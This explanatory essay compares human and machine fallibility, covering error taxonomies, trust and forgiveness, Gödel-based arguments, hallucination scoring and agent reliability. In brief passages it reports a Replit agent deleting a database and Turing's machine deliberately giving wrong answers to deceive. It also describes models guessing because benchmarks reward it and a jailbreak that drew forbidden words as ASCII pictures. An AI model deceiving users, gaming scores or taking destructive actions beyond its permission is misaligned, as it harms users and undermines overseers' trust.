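# Human and machine fallibility: forgiveness, trust and accountability when AI systems make mistakes

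## What do error, reliability and trust mean for people and for machines?

Fallibility means being liable to error, even when working normally and in good faith. People are fallible, and they deal with one another's errors by making allowances, accepting apologies, checking each other's work and sometimes going to court. Machines that forecast, advise and act on people's behalf are fallible too. Psychologists, philosophers, lawyers and engineers study how the errors of such machines differ from human ones, whether people respond to them more harshly, and who should answer for the harm. They all use the terms error, reliability, trust and forgiveness, but not always with the same meanings.

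A driver on her way to work runs into traffic and takes another route that she thinks will be faster. She arrives 20 minutes later than usual, and a colleague tells her that the traffic was not as bad as it looked. Most people would shrug this off, and very few would resolve never to rely on their own judgement again. If a GPS navigator had chosen the same detour, though, many would hesitate to use it the next time. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) introduces a set of forecasting experiments with this example. It is an illustration rather than evidence, since nobody followed any real drivers, but it involves most of the terms this section discusses. The driver and the GPS each make an error of some kind, yet she still relies on herself and hesitates to rely on the GPS. It is not obvious whether this means she has lost trust in the GPS, or whether shrugging off her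 own mistake counts as forgiveness.

### Errors of functioning and errors of conclusion

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing answered the complaint that machines cannot make mistakes by distinguishing two kinds of error. An error of functioning occurs when a mechanical or electrical fault makes the machine behave in a way its designers did not intend. An error of conclusion is a false output, which a machine can produce even when it has no fault.

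A machine can make errors of conclusion only when someone attaches a meaning to its output. The typed characters "0 = 1", for example, are false only when read as an equation. Turing also gave the less contrived example of a machine that draws general conclusions from particular observations, as scientists do. Any such method will occasionally lead to a wrong result, even when the machine works properly.

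A clear modern error of functioning occurred in August 2025 at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models. A language model writes by calculating a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) and then picking from the likely ones. According to *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Anthropic's engineers deployed a faulty configuration to some servers on August 25, which occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear in the context. A user who asked a question in English might see Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the answer. The engineers identified the fault and reversed the change on September 2.

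An example of an error of conclusion comes from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn.

Kalai and colleagues trace such falsehoods to ordinary training rather than to a malfunction. Developers first fit a model to the statistical patterns in a large body of text, but birthdays have no pattern to learn, because nothing else about a person indicates the date. Their analysis implies that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance. But most of the tests developers use to judge their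 models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a blind guess at a birthday, with an expected score of about 1/365, scores better on average than admitting ignorance.

So a false statement by a language model is usually an error of conclusion, but faults can also cause false statements. Another of the bugs that Anthropic found in 2025 sometimes excluded the most probable token, which could easily lead to a wrong word. A reader has no good way to tell whether a false statement came from a fault or an error of conclusion. Even Anthropic had trouble at first distinguishing the complaints it received from the normal variation in user feedback.

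A later case had a mix of causes. In the spring of 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had got worse. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026), Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes. One contained a bug, which counts as an error of functioning. The software was supposed to clear the model's older reasoning once, after a session had been idle for more than an hour, but it kept doing so at every turn, so the model seemed forgetful and repeated itself. The other two changes were bad judgement by people. The engineers lowered the default amount of reasoning and told the model to keep its answers short. These changes worked as intended, but the quality of the work suffered.

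Turing's terms need a little stretching to cover these cases. He had mechanical and electrical faults in mind, but in the Claude Code case the hardware correctly executed the wrong instructions, so "designed" has to refer to the whole system, including its software. "Error of conclusion" is also an imperfect fit, since nobody designed a chatbot to invent birthdays. Its developers wanted true answers and trained it towards something that only approximates them. The label still seems right to me, because an engineer who searched the machine for a broken part would not find one.

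### Slips, lapses and mistakes

The usual classes of human error come from the psychologist James Reason. *Error Messages* (Darby, 2014), a review of Reason's book *A Life in Error*, traces them to an error he made while preparing tea one afternoon in the early 1970s. His cat came in howling for food, and he put a spoonful of cat food in the teapot.

Reason defined an error as a planned sequence of mental or physical activities that fails to reach its goal for reasons other than chance. A pedestrian struck down by falling space debris has failed to cross the street but has made no error. He divided errors into failures of execution and failures of planning. Slips and lapses are failures of execution, in which the plan is sound but the action departs from it. An onlooker can see a slip, such as turning the wrong knob, while a lapse, such as forgetting something, is hidden. Mistakes are failures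 of planning, in which the person carries out the plan exactly but the plan is wrong.

*To Err is Human* (2000), an influential American report on patient safety from the Institute of Medicine, illustrates the difference between slips and mistakes with two medical examples. A doctor who chooses the right drug but writes 10 mg when she meant 1 mg has made a slip, while one who prescribes the wrong drug because he has misdiagnosed the patient has made a mistake. Patients can die of either, but mistakes are harder to notice, partly because it is often unclear what the right plan would have been.

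Reason later added violations, in which someone deliberately breaks a rule. At Chernobyl in 1986, the operators first let the reactor's power fall too low, which was a slip. They then continued their test against the safety procedures, which was a violation. The addition matters for forgiveness because people can make slips, lapses and mistakes in good faith, while deliberately breaking a rule raises different questions about their motives.

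These classes only partly match Turing's. Mistakes resemble errors of conclusion, because the driver and the GPS both acted on a wrong estimate of the traffic, and in both cases the action went as intended. Slips fit errors of functioning much less well. Reason's brain was working normally when he filled the teapot. He was in a familiar kitchen, carrying out two habitual routines with his mind elsewhere, and he was sure that there was nothing random about the result. Healthy human attention produces occasional slips, whereas a misconfigured server is a breakdown, and its closer human counterpart would be something like a seizure.

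Reason's scheme makes sense only when there is an intention behind the action, as the Institute of Medicine stressed. This makes the scheme harder to apply to machines. For a navigation system or a chatbot, the easiest intentions to identify are those of the people who built it and the people who use it, and the two groups may intend different things.

### Reliability, reliance and trust

Accuracy is the share of cases that a person or a machine gets right. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses "reliability" to mean how consistently and predictably a system performs, how well it keeps working when conditions change, and how bad its failures get. Two systems with the same accuracy can therefore differ greatly in reliability.

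People rely on something when they act on the expectation that it will perform, as they do with bridges, timetables and each other. Most philosophers think that trust is reliance plus something else, and much of their debate about what else it requires goes back to Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986).

Baier imagines that somebody has poisoned food on the shelves of the local shop. Customers may have to keep buying food there, and they may count on the new security guards to frighten off any poisoner among their fellow shoppers. They then rely on the other shoppers' fear, but no longer trust them. For Baier, trust depends on goodwill. To trust someone, in her account, is to leave them an opportunity to do harm, confident that they will not take it.

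She distinguished trust from mere reliance by what can happen when things go wrong. Those who trust "can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". Immanuel Kant kept such regular habits that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because he had never undertaken to tell them the time. *Trust*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the similar example of an alarm clock that breaks, which may disappoint its owner but does not betray anyone.

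Few philosophers now accept the goodwill account as it stands. People seem able to trust strangers without assuming any particular goodwill towards themselves, perhaps because they count on a stranger's common decency. A confidence trickster, meanwhile, relies on his victim's goodwill without trusting the victim. Some writers no longer require a motive such as goodwill and treat trust as the judgement that relying on someone carries little risk. If they are right, a driver can trust her GPS in the same sense that she trusts a friend who knows the roads. Their critics object that this leaves no room for betrayal, which was the reason for distinguishing trust from reliance.

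The philosopher Karen Jones holds that people can rely on machinery but can trust only agents, "natural or artificial", according to *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The phrase leaves open whether an AI system might some day qualify. Firms and government bodies count as agents here, so a driver may merely rely on her navigation system but trust the company that sold it to her. If the company knew that its traffic data were bad, an agent she trusted has let her down.

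### Continued use, excuse and forgiveness

Suppose an analyst gives her manager a sales forecast that turns out badly wrong. The manager might keep using her forecasts. He might discover that another department had sent her false figures, and conclude that she was not to blame. Or he might conclude that she had been careless, but eventually stop resenting it. In everyday speech, people could call any of these responses forgiveness.

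Philosophers usually reserve the word "forgiveness" for cases in which someone was at fault, for example through carelessness. According to *Forgiveness*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, to excuse someone is to see that what they did was not their fault, because, say, they had no choice or could not have known better. To forgive them is to still judge that they were at fault and had no good excuse, but to stop holding it against them. On the most common account, this means giving up resentment. A complete excuse therefore leaves nothing to forgive. Some psychologists use the word more broadly and count simply getting over a wrong as forgiveness, but this still requires that a wrong was done.

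Continued use is also a separate matter from forgiveness. A victim can forgive a dangerous repeat offender and still refuse further contact with him. Baier's shoppers keep buying groceries in a place where they forgive nobody. The decision to use a source again depends mostly on an estimate of how it will perform next time, compared with the available alternatives.

These distinctions matter for the common claim that people forgive machines less than they forgive each other. Anyone can stop using a GPS that makes mistakes. Excusing it is a stranger idea, although a driver might well say that it had no way of knowing about the roadworks. Forgiving it, in the philosophical sense, would require blaming it first, and most drivers would probably direct any serious blame at the people who made it.

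The best-known experiments measure continued use of an algorithm, and "trust" in this literature often means little more than confidence. In the first study by Dietvorst and colleagues, 361 participants, acting as admissions officers, forecast how well business students had done. Some first saw how a statistical model's forecasts compared with the true results. All of them then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus for accuracy, and afterwards rated their confidence in the model and in themselves from 1 to 5. An open question asked for their thoughts and feelings about the model, but none of the rating scales dealt with fault or resentment. *To err is human, not algorithmic* (Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova, 2021) likewise describes algorithm aversion in terms of trusting and using algorithms less after seeing them err.

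Headlines tend to say "forgive" when a study measured trust. Quartz, in *People dump AI advisors that give bad advice while they forgive humans*, reported on an experiment at the University of Wisconsin in which 160 students scheduled hospital rooms with advice from either a computer system or a human specialist. Halfway through the 14 trials the adviser gave them bad advice, and many of the students using the computer then began to ignore it. The students had reported how much they trusted their adviser, and the researchers could see whether they kept taking the advice. Neither measure shows forgiveness, because a student may stop using the computer without resenting it, expecting only that its next answer will also be bad, or may keep taking the specialist's advice while still annoyed with her. To learn about forgiveness, an experimenter would have to ask the students whom they blamed for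 the bad advice and whether they still resented it.

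## Is fallibility what sets human thinking apart?

Many people take the proverb "To err is human" to contrast people with machines. It could mean that machines do not make mistakes, or that the human mind, despite its mistakes, can reach truths that no machine can. Or perhaps people err for distinctive reasons, because their lives are short and their brains have limited capacity. Some writers care less about the errors than about their consequences, since a mistake can hurt the person who made it, and people may trust each other partly because of that. Of these claims, only the first, that machines make no mistakes, would make error itself distinctively human.

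### Can a machine make a mistake?

When Turing defended the idea of thinking machines in 1950, he listed things that people said no machine would ever do, including having a sense of humour, falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, and making mistakes. He found the last claim curious and was tempted to answer, "Are they any the worse for that?" He thought people made most such claims because they had seen thousands of machines, each built for one narrow job, and had concluded that all machines must be like that.

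Turing first tried to make sense of the complaint through his imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and must work out which is which. On this reading, the interrogator could set both players sums and pick out the machine by its "deadly accuracy". Turing replied that a machine programmed for the game would make mistakes on purpose. In a sample dialogue earlier in his paper, a player takes about 30 seconds to add 34957 to 70764 and answers 105621, which is 100 too low. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing*, this is the computer imitating a human by getting a simple sum wrong.

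A deliberate wrong answer is hardly an error in James Reason's sense, though, because it achieves its goal of fooling the interrogator. Turing admitted that this reading of the complaint was still not sympathetic enough, and distinguished errors of functioning from errors of conclusion. He allowed that the abstract machines philosophers like to discuss can never make errors of functioning, because they are mathematical fictions and cannot break down. But a machine in perfect working order can still make errors of conclusion, such as the three wrong birthdays for Adam Kalai, so error does not separate people from machines.

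### The argument from Gödel's theorem

The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose claim that people can see the truth of mathematical statements that a given machine can never prove. They have to explain away human fallibility, because their argument depends on people being right about these statements.

The argument concerns formal systems, which consist of axioms (starting assumptions) and rules for proving further statements from them. A system is consistent if it cannot prove both a statement and its negation. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed how to construct, for any consistent system that covers simple arithmetic, a statement G that amounts to "this system cannot prove G". He coded proofs as numbers, so that checking a proof becomes simple arithmetic. If the system proved G, it would therefore also prove that a proof of G exists. That is the negation of G, so the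 system would be inconsistent. So a consistent system cannot prove G, and since this is what G states, G is true.

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, used Gödel's theorem to argue that no machine is an adequate model of the mind. A machine has a finite number of parts, so it has a definite number of types of operation and of built-in assumptions. In principle, someone could write the assumptions down as axioms and the operations as rules. Whatever the machine can produce as true then corresponds to a theorem of that formal system. If the system is consistent and covers arithmetic, it has a Gödel sentence, which the machine can never produce as true. But a person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the sentence is true, and so can do something the machine cannot.

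Adding G to the machine's axioms makes a different machine with a different Gödel sentence. A routine that keeps adding Gödel sentences has the same problem, because a finite rule has to specify the routine, and Gödel's method then applies to the enlarged system. Lucas compares the dispute to a game in which his opponent first specifies any machine he likes, and Lucas then points to something it cannot do.

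Many critics have attacked the step in which the person sees that G is true. Gödel's reasoning establishes only that G is true *if the system is consistent*, and the machine can derive that conditional statement too. To go further than the machine, the person has to know that the system is consistent. But Gödel's second theorem states that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so if a person's mind were such a system, she could not prove her own consistency either. Lucas answers that a mind may use informal arguments from outside the system, but the question at issue is whether any of her arguments fall outside it.

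The philosopher Hilary Putnam suggested to Lucas that people might be inconsistent machines. In classical logic any statement follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent machine can produce every statement, including its own Gödel sentence. Lucas replied that human beings are "not so much inconsistent as fallible". He argued that people give up one side of a contradiction when they notice it, and that they are not prepared to assert just anything. He called human inconsistencies "mistakes rather than set policies" and compared them to the occasional malfunctioning of a machine.

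This defence treats human mistakes as something like errors of functioning, accidents that don't affect how the mind really works. But healthy minds produce slips too, such as Reason's with the cat food. A full account of how a mind works has to include them, which makes it unclear which consistent system Lucas means. Lucas himself has also raised the possibility that the contradiction lies too deep for anyone to notice or use, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*.

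### Turing's plea for fair play

Turing had answered this argument in a 1947 lecture at Burlington House in London, 14 years before Lucas published it. The lecture was the first public one to mention computer intelligence, according to the University of Auckland's *Alan Turing*.

Turing's answer starts from his own theorem, which is closely related to Gödel's. For any machine that answers yes-or-no questions, there are some questions about the behaviour of machines that it will either answer wrongly or never answer. A machine that must never be wrong therefore has to leave some questions unanswered. In the lecture, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Turing proposed letting the machine give occasional wrong answers instead. Human mathematicians blunder when they try new techniques, and he asked for "fair play" for the machine. "If a machine is expected to be infallible,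 it cannot also be intelligent", he said, but the theorems do not establish how much intelligence a machine might show if it does not claim to be infallible.

Turing's point is that the theorems restrict only procedures that never give a wrong answer, not that mistakes make a machine intelligent. Much intelligent work uses procedures that can be wrong. Turing had already written in a 1946 report that a machine could probably play very good chess if its designers accepted the risk of occasional serious mistakes. A program that followed every possible line of play to the end would never blunder, but it would never finish its first move. A program can play if it judges positions by rules of thumb instead, at the risk of making mistakes.

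Turing returned to the subject in 1950. He conceded that people feel superior when they find a question a machine must get wrong, but he thought they give wrong answers too often themselves to be very pleased about it. He added that outwitting one machine is not the same as outwitting all of them. Lucas answered that he was asking only whether minds and machines are the same, not whether minds are better. His opponent has to name a single machine that can do everything a mind can do, so Lucas needs to beat only one machine at a time. This answers Turing's point about outwitting all machines at once, but not his 1947 argument, because Lucas needs a person to be right about the Gödel sentence every time, and Turing denied that people are that reliable.

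### Penrose on errors that people can correct

Penrose (1996), in a reply to critics of his book *Shadows of the Mind*, accepted that mathematicians often make errors but denied that this mattered. He argued that mathematical errors are correctable because there is an impersonal standard to measure them against, and that with enough time and perseverance mathematicians can normally tell whether their arguments are right. He was interested in what humans can perceive in principle. He claimed that this ideal lies beyond computation, and asked how mathematicians could aim at it and come close if they were merely computational.

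His own version of the Gödel argument concerns this ideal. Suppose a formal system F captures every method of proof available to humans. Proofs are meant to justify belief, so a mathematician who supposes that she "is" F must also suppose that F proves only truths. She must then suppose the same of F′, which is F with the added assumption "I am F", and she concludes that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true. She used only human reasoning and the assumption that she is F, so F′ should be able to prove this sentence too. But F′ cannot prove its own Gödel sentence. So she is not F, and the same reasoning applies to any other such system.

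The philosopher David Chalmers thinks the weakest step in Penrose's argument is the claim that people know their own reasoning is sound. He argues that this claim is contradictory in itself. Penrose replied that the contradiction disappears if the reasoner makes claims only about statements of the form "this computation never stops". Even if that repair works, it doesn't show whether human reasoning about such statements is sound.

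Drew McDermott, a computer scientist, doubted that working mathematicians resemble Penrose's ideal. His example, given in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. The proof stood for 11 years before Percy Heawood found the flaw. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the theorem in 1976, but needed a computer to check their cases. Penrose counts Kempe's error as correctable, and points out that the attempt provided an important ingredient of Appel and Haken's proof.

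Penrose asked how a machine could approach a standard beyond computation. One way is to let it give wrong answers at first and correct them later. No machine can decide correctly, for every program, whether that program will run for ever. But a machine can start by answering "it runs for ever", then run the program and change its answer if the program stops. It changes its answer at most once, and its final answer is always right, although while the program is still running, nobody can tell from the machine whether its current answer is final. Logicians have studied such trial-and-error machines since the 1960s.

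Penrose thinks mathematicians can sometimes guarantee that a set of rules is sound, and that the guarantee then extends to the Gödel sentence of those rules. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the logician Martin Davis sided with Turing against Penrose in 2000. In Turing's view, mathematicians and computers both use computable processes to judge whether statements are correct, so both will sometimes be wrong, and the computer need not do worse.

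The history of logic gives that view some support. Writing down a Gödel sentence is a mechanical task, so any special insight would have to lie in seeing that the axioms are consistent, and some very good logicians have failed to see this correctly. Gottlob Frege built a foundation for arithmetic, then learned from a 1902 letter by Bertrand Russell that it contained a contradiction. Alonzo Church and W. V. Quine later published systems that also turned out to be inconsistent. People could correct these errors, as Penrose says, but correcting one system did not guarantee that the next would be consistent. Penrose warns that if mathematical reasoning were fundamentally unsound, all of science would collapse with it. That is a good reason to think mathematical reasoning is mostly sound, but a weaker reason to think anyone can be certain that it is.

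Gödel was more careful than either man. In a 1951 lecture he concluded that either the human mind surpasses any finite machine or some mathematical problems of a certain type are absolutely unsolvable. Lucas is confident that Gödel rejected the second option. The philosopher Peter Koellner stresses that Gödel did not argue that his theorems alone rule out a mechanical mind. Panu Raatikainen counters the popularity of Lucas's claims by pointing to a long line of logicians and philosophers, starting with Gödel and Turing. If Turing was right, intelligence of any kind is liable to error, so people would share their fallibility with any sufficiently intelligent machine.

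### Limited time, computation and communication

People and machines might still make mistakes for different reasons. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, traces much of what characterizes human thinking to three limits. People have little time, a fixed amount of computing power in a single brain, and no way to copy the contents of one brain into another.

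People have limited time, so they have to learn from limited data. Early humans had to recognise a tiger after few examples, because they would not have survived thousands of encounters. People also have to divide their time between exploring, which brings information, and exploiting what they already know. Information is worth more to someone with many decisions still ahead, so people should explore less as they get older, which may help to explain childhood. Even a person who did nothing but learn would have less than a million hours in which to do it. AlphaGo, the program that beat one of the world's best Go players, learned from many human lifetimes of simulated play. The text used to train GPT-3, a 2020 language model, would take more than 5,000 years to read aloud.

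Griffiths traces the human talent for learning quickly to a shortage of data. A learner with few examples has to rely on inductive bias, the machine learning term for whatever influences a conclusion besides the data. A child who has met one dog can recognize the next by its shape, but the same bias that lets her learn so quickly will also lead her to call a fox a dog.

Limited computation explains why people break problems into parts. Any position of a Rubik's cube can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, but no one could memorise the gigantic lookup table of shortest solutions. The fastest human solvers take about 50 moves, using methods that have intermediate goals, such as completing one side, and fit into a short booklet. Go experts sometimes find a computer's moves alien because they cannot identify the goal behind them. Griffiths thinks this is unsurprising, since a program with enough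 computing power can choose a move for a slight advantage many steps later.

People cannot copy one another's experience directly, so they teach, talk, write and set up institutions such as scientific journals. These let knowledge accumulate over more than one short life. Griffiths pointed out that machines can transfer data directly, and expected that AI systems might therefore do without language or teaching.

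Griffiths also uses the limits on human computation to explain why psychologists and computer scientists see people differently. Psychologists tend to see people as error-prone and often irrational, while computer scientists admire them for solving so many kinds of problem so efficiently. He thinks both are right, because limited computation forces people to use shortcuts, which cause errors, and has also made them good at deciding where to direct their thought.

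### A bias that makes the best of scarce thought

Falk Lieder and Griffiths call their study of this trade-off resource-rational analysis. In the classical theory, a rational person takes the action with the highest expected value, however much effort it takes to find. A resource-rational person also chooses how much to think. For each possible stretch of thinking *c*, she takes the expected value of the best action she could pick afterwards, subtracts a penalty for the effort *c* takes, and chooses the *c* with the highest result.

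In 2018, Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues applied the idea to anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to stay too close to the number they started from. Suppose someone is asked when George Washington became president. She does not know, but she knows that the United States declared independence in 1776, so she starts there and adjusts. The right answer is 1789, so her starting point is 13 years off. For simplicity, assume that each step of thought halves the remaining gap, and that she loses one point for each step and one for each year of error.

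| Steps of thought | Years still wrong | Cost of thinking | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 0 | 13 |
| 1 | 6.5 | 1 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 3.25 | 2 | 5.25 |
| 3 | 1.63 | 3 | 4.63 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 4 | 4.81 |

She does best to stop after three steps and say 1787. Her answer is wrong in a predictable direction, towards the anchor, but a fourth step would lose her more points than it gained. If each step took two points off her score, she should stop after two steps and be more than three years out. If each took off a tenth of a point, she should take seven steps and get almost exactly the right date.

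In two experiments, Lieder and his colleagues separately varied the penalties for taking time and for making errors. People adjusted their estimates less when the penalty for time was higher and more when the penalty for errors was higher, as the theory predicts. The penalties were set in advance, which addresses the objection that one can always find some burden of thinking that makes an error look sensible after the fact. The results support the explanation for anchoring, but they do not show that other biases can be explained the same way, and the theory seems unlikely to explain why someone would put cat food in a teapot.

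In this analysis, error is not unique to humans. A computer with the same starting point and the same costs should stop at the same wrong answer. Griffiths likewise says that his three limits are not unique to people, since all vertebrates share them. He expects a machine to resemble people when it faces all three limits at once. His example is a space probe with little power and a slow link to Earth, which would have to draw its own conclusions from the data it could gather.

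### Machines have limits too

AI systems also run short of data, computation and context, as research and incidents from 2025 and 2026 show. The invented birthdays came from a shortage of data. Anthropic's engineers limited computation when they cut the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code. This was much the same trade as in the Washington example, except that the engineers chose when the model should stop thinking. The bug that deleted the model's earlier reasoning left it short of context.

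Griffiths's partial answer is that human limits are fixed, while a machine's depend mostly on its owner's budget and purposes. Engineers can turn a model's reasoning back up in an afternoon, but no one can double a tired doctor's working memory. This difference is important over years of development but matters less during a task, because the system then has only the data, computation and context its makers have allowed it. Some data are also scarce however much a developer spends. Griffiths mentions particle physics and cosmology, and most people's birthdays are a more ordinary example.

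His expectation about language has proved less accurate. The chatbots that became popular after 2020 learned from a vast amount of human writing, and they write out their reasoning. People developed language and step-by-step methods to cope with having small, separate brains, and chatbots now use both, although their hardware did not require it. So even the causes of error no longer divide neatly into human and mechanical ones, because a model may reproduce a human mental shortcut simply because it was common in the training text.

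### Minding one's mistakes

In a 1949 speech, the brain surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson argued that machines differ from people because they cannot feel. No mechanism, he said, could feel grief when its valves fuse or "be made miserable by its mistakes". Turing quoted the speech and suspected that many complaints about what machines cannot do were really this same objection. He replied that by Jefferson's standard no one could be sure that other people think, since the only way to find out would be to be them. In practice, he wrote, people follow "the polite convention that everyone thinks".

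This is a fair reply to anyone who claims to know that machines could never mind their mistakes, but it gives no reason to believe that any particular machine does. A chatbot can type a fluent apology whether or not it feels anything. For people, misery is a large part of making a mistake. A nurse who gives the wrong dose may lie awake over it for weeks, and her colleagues will treat her differently depending on whether she seems to care.

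In *The Atomic Human* (2024), Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, asks what would be left of human intelligence if machines took over one capability after another. "Atomic" has its old sense of "indivisible" here. Lawrence's answer has more to do with vulnerability than with ability. People are mortal, depend on one another, and can communicate only a fraction of what they think. In his view, trust between people grows out of these shared weaknesses, which machines do not have.

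However, vulnerability and fallibility are different. A chess player who never made a bad move could still fall ill, and a chatbot makes mistakes even though it has no body to injure. Lawrence's argument therefore shows at most that an error has consequences for a person that it does not have for a machine, and that this affects how other people can relate to whoever made it. It does not show that fallibility sets human thinking apart.

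One person's vulnerability may give others a reason to rely on her without trusting her. A surgeon who botches an operation may lose her licence, for example, so her patients can expect her to be careful. This resembles Baier's poisoned shop, where the customers rely on one another's fear without trusting one another. Vulnerability seems more likely to support trust if the surgeon cares about her patients because she has been ill herself or knows that she could be. Such care is closer to the goodwill that Baier had in mind, but vulnerability does not guarantee it, since confidence tricksters are vulnerable too. Trust does not require similar vulnerability either, since small children trust parents who are much less vulnerable than they are.

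A machine's owner can supply the first sort of reason. If a company has to pay for its chatbot's errors, it has something to fear, which gives its customers some ground for relying on the chatbot, though the payments would not make the chatbot care about the customers.

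## How do AI errors differ from human errors?

Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, worry less about how often language models err than about how strange the errors are. They argue that AI needs new precautions, since existing ones come from long experience with human mistakes. For example, casinos rotate their dealers because anyone who does the same task for too long makes mistakes, and surgical teams count their instruments so that none stays inside the patient.

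They say human mistakes cluster at the edges of what a person knows. Someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong, and may well answer "I don't know" to the next. People also make more mistakes when they are tired or distracted. They say a language model's mistakes are spread fairly evenly across topics, so a model might be as likely to get a calculus question wrong as to claim that cabbages eat goats. The model also sounds as confident when it is wrong as when it is right.

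The same essay describes some AI errors that resemble human ones. Small changes to the wording of a question can change a model's answer, and pollsters see this in people too. Some models guess familiar place names such as "America" when asked about less familiar places. Schneier and Sanders suggest this may be a form of the availability heuristic, the human tendency to go with whatever comes to mind first. Some tricks that con artists use on people, such as pretending to be someone else, also work on chatbots. Other tricks that work on chatbots would not fool a person. For example, one research group got a model to answer dangerous questions by drawing the words as pictures made of typed symbols.

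These similar errors may have different causes. A model that says "America" too often may be repeating a common word from its training text, while a person who does so may be saving effort. But the similarities mean that some precautions developed for people, such as wording questions carefully, also make sense for machines. The essay dates from January 2025, and later measurements make it possible to check its two main claims, that AI errors are scattered and that they come without warning.

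### Why language models guess

The lack of warning comes partly from how developers train and test models. As with the invented birthdays, a guess scores better on most tests than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues trace such invented facts, known as hallucinations, to a failure of classification. If a model cannot separate true statements of some kind from false ones, it will produce some of the false ones. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) had already shown that models whose probabilities match how often things are true must produce such falsehoods at some minimum rate, even under ideal conditions. Further training can reduce the rate but tends to make the probabilities less accurate.

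A penalty for wrong answers would change this. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one and "I don't know" scores zero. A guess with a probability *p* of being right then scores *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 on average, which beats "I don't know" only when the model is more likely to be right than wrong. Kalai and colleagues therefore want the owners of the main existing tests to change their scoring. They doubt that adding separate tests for hallucination would be enough, since developers would still train their models to do well on the popular ones.

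Artificial Analysis, an independent AI testing firm, launched a test with such a penalty, AA-Omniscience, in November 2025. It covers business, law, health, science, software and the humanities. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the current version has 3,000 open-answer questions, which each model answers once without any tools, so it cannot look anything up. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

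The firm also reports a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

The formula excludes right answers. A rate of 50% means that the model gave wrong answers to half of the questions it failed to get right, and those questions may be a small part of the test. A model that declined every question would have a perfect rate of zero.

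In late October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for its successor Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. The published rates, accuracies and net scores allow a rough estimate of how many wrong answers some of these models gave. The last column leaves out partial answers and shows how often a full answer would have misled the reader.

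| Model | Right, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of full answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | about 57% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 50% | 21% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 11% | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 4% | 4% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has the best net score of any model on the test, 67, despite a high hallucination rate, because it answers so many questions correctly that few are left for it to guess at. Gemini 4 Argon fully answers only about half the questions, but those answers are rarely wrong. Readers might prefer Fable if they can check the answers, but otherwise they might be better off with Argon.

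Schneier and Sanders' claim that AI mistakes come without signs of ignorance is therefore still largely true of some leading models but no longer true of others. Newer models have not always done better. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, but it rose again to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Google's rate also rose when Carbon replaced Argon, although Carbon's accuracy was ten percentage points higher.

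The test has no human results for comparison, and people also guess, especially in quizzes that don't penalise wrong answers. It also provides little evidence about chatbots that can search the web. But the differences between models of similar ability suggest that guessing depends on developers' choices as well as on the limits of what a model has learned. Artificial Analysis now includes the hallucination rate in its main ranking, with half the weight of accuracy, which partly makes the change in scoring that Kalai and colleagues asked for.

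### Measuring reliability separately from accuracy

Quiz questions test what a model knows, but companies increasingly use models as agents that carry out tasks such as changing a booking or editing files. An agent's error may do damage before anyone sees it. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University borrowed four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

- **Consistency** is whether the agent gets the same result when it repeats a task under the same conditions.
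- **Robustness** is whether it keeps working when a tool fails, a date format changes or a customer words a request differently.
- **Predictability** is whether its stated confidence shows when it is likely to fail.
- **Safety** is how often it breaks a rule and how much harm results. A misplaced comma and a deleted database, such as the one that Replit's coding agent destroyed in 2025, both count as one failure in an accuracy score.

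They split these into twelve metrics. The simplest, outcome consistency, uses the share *p* of attempts at a task that succeed. The score for the task is

(2*p* − 1)²

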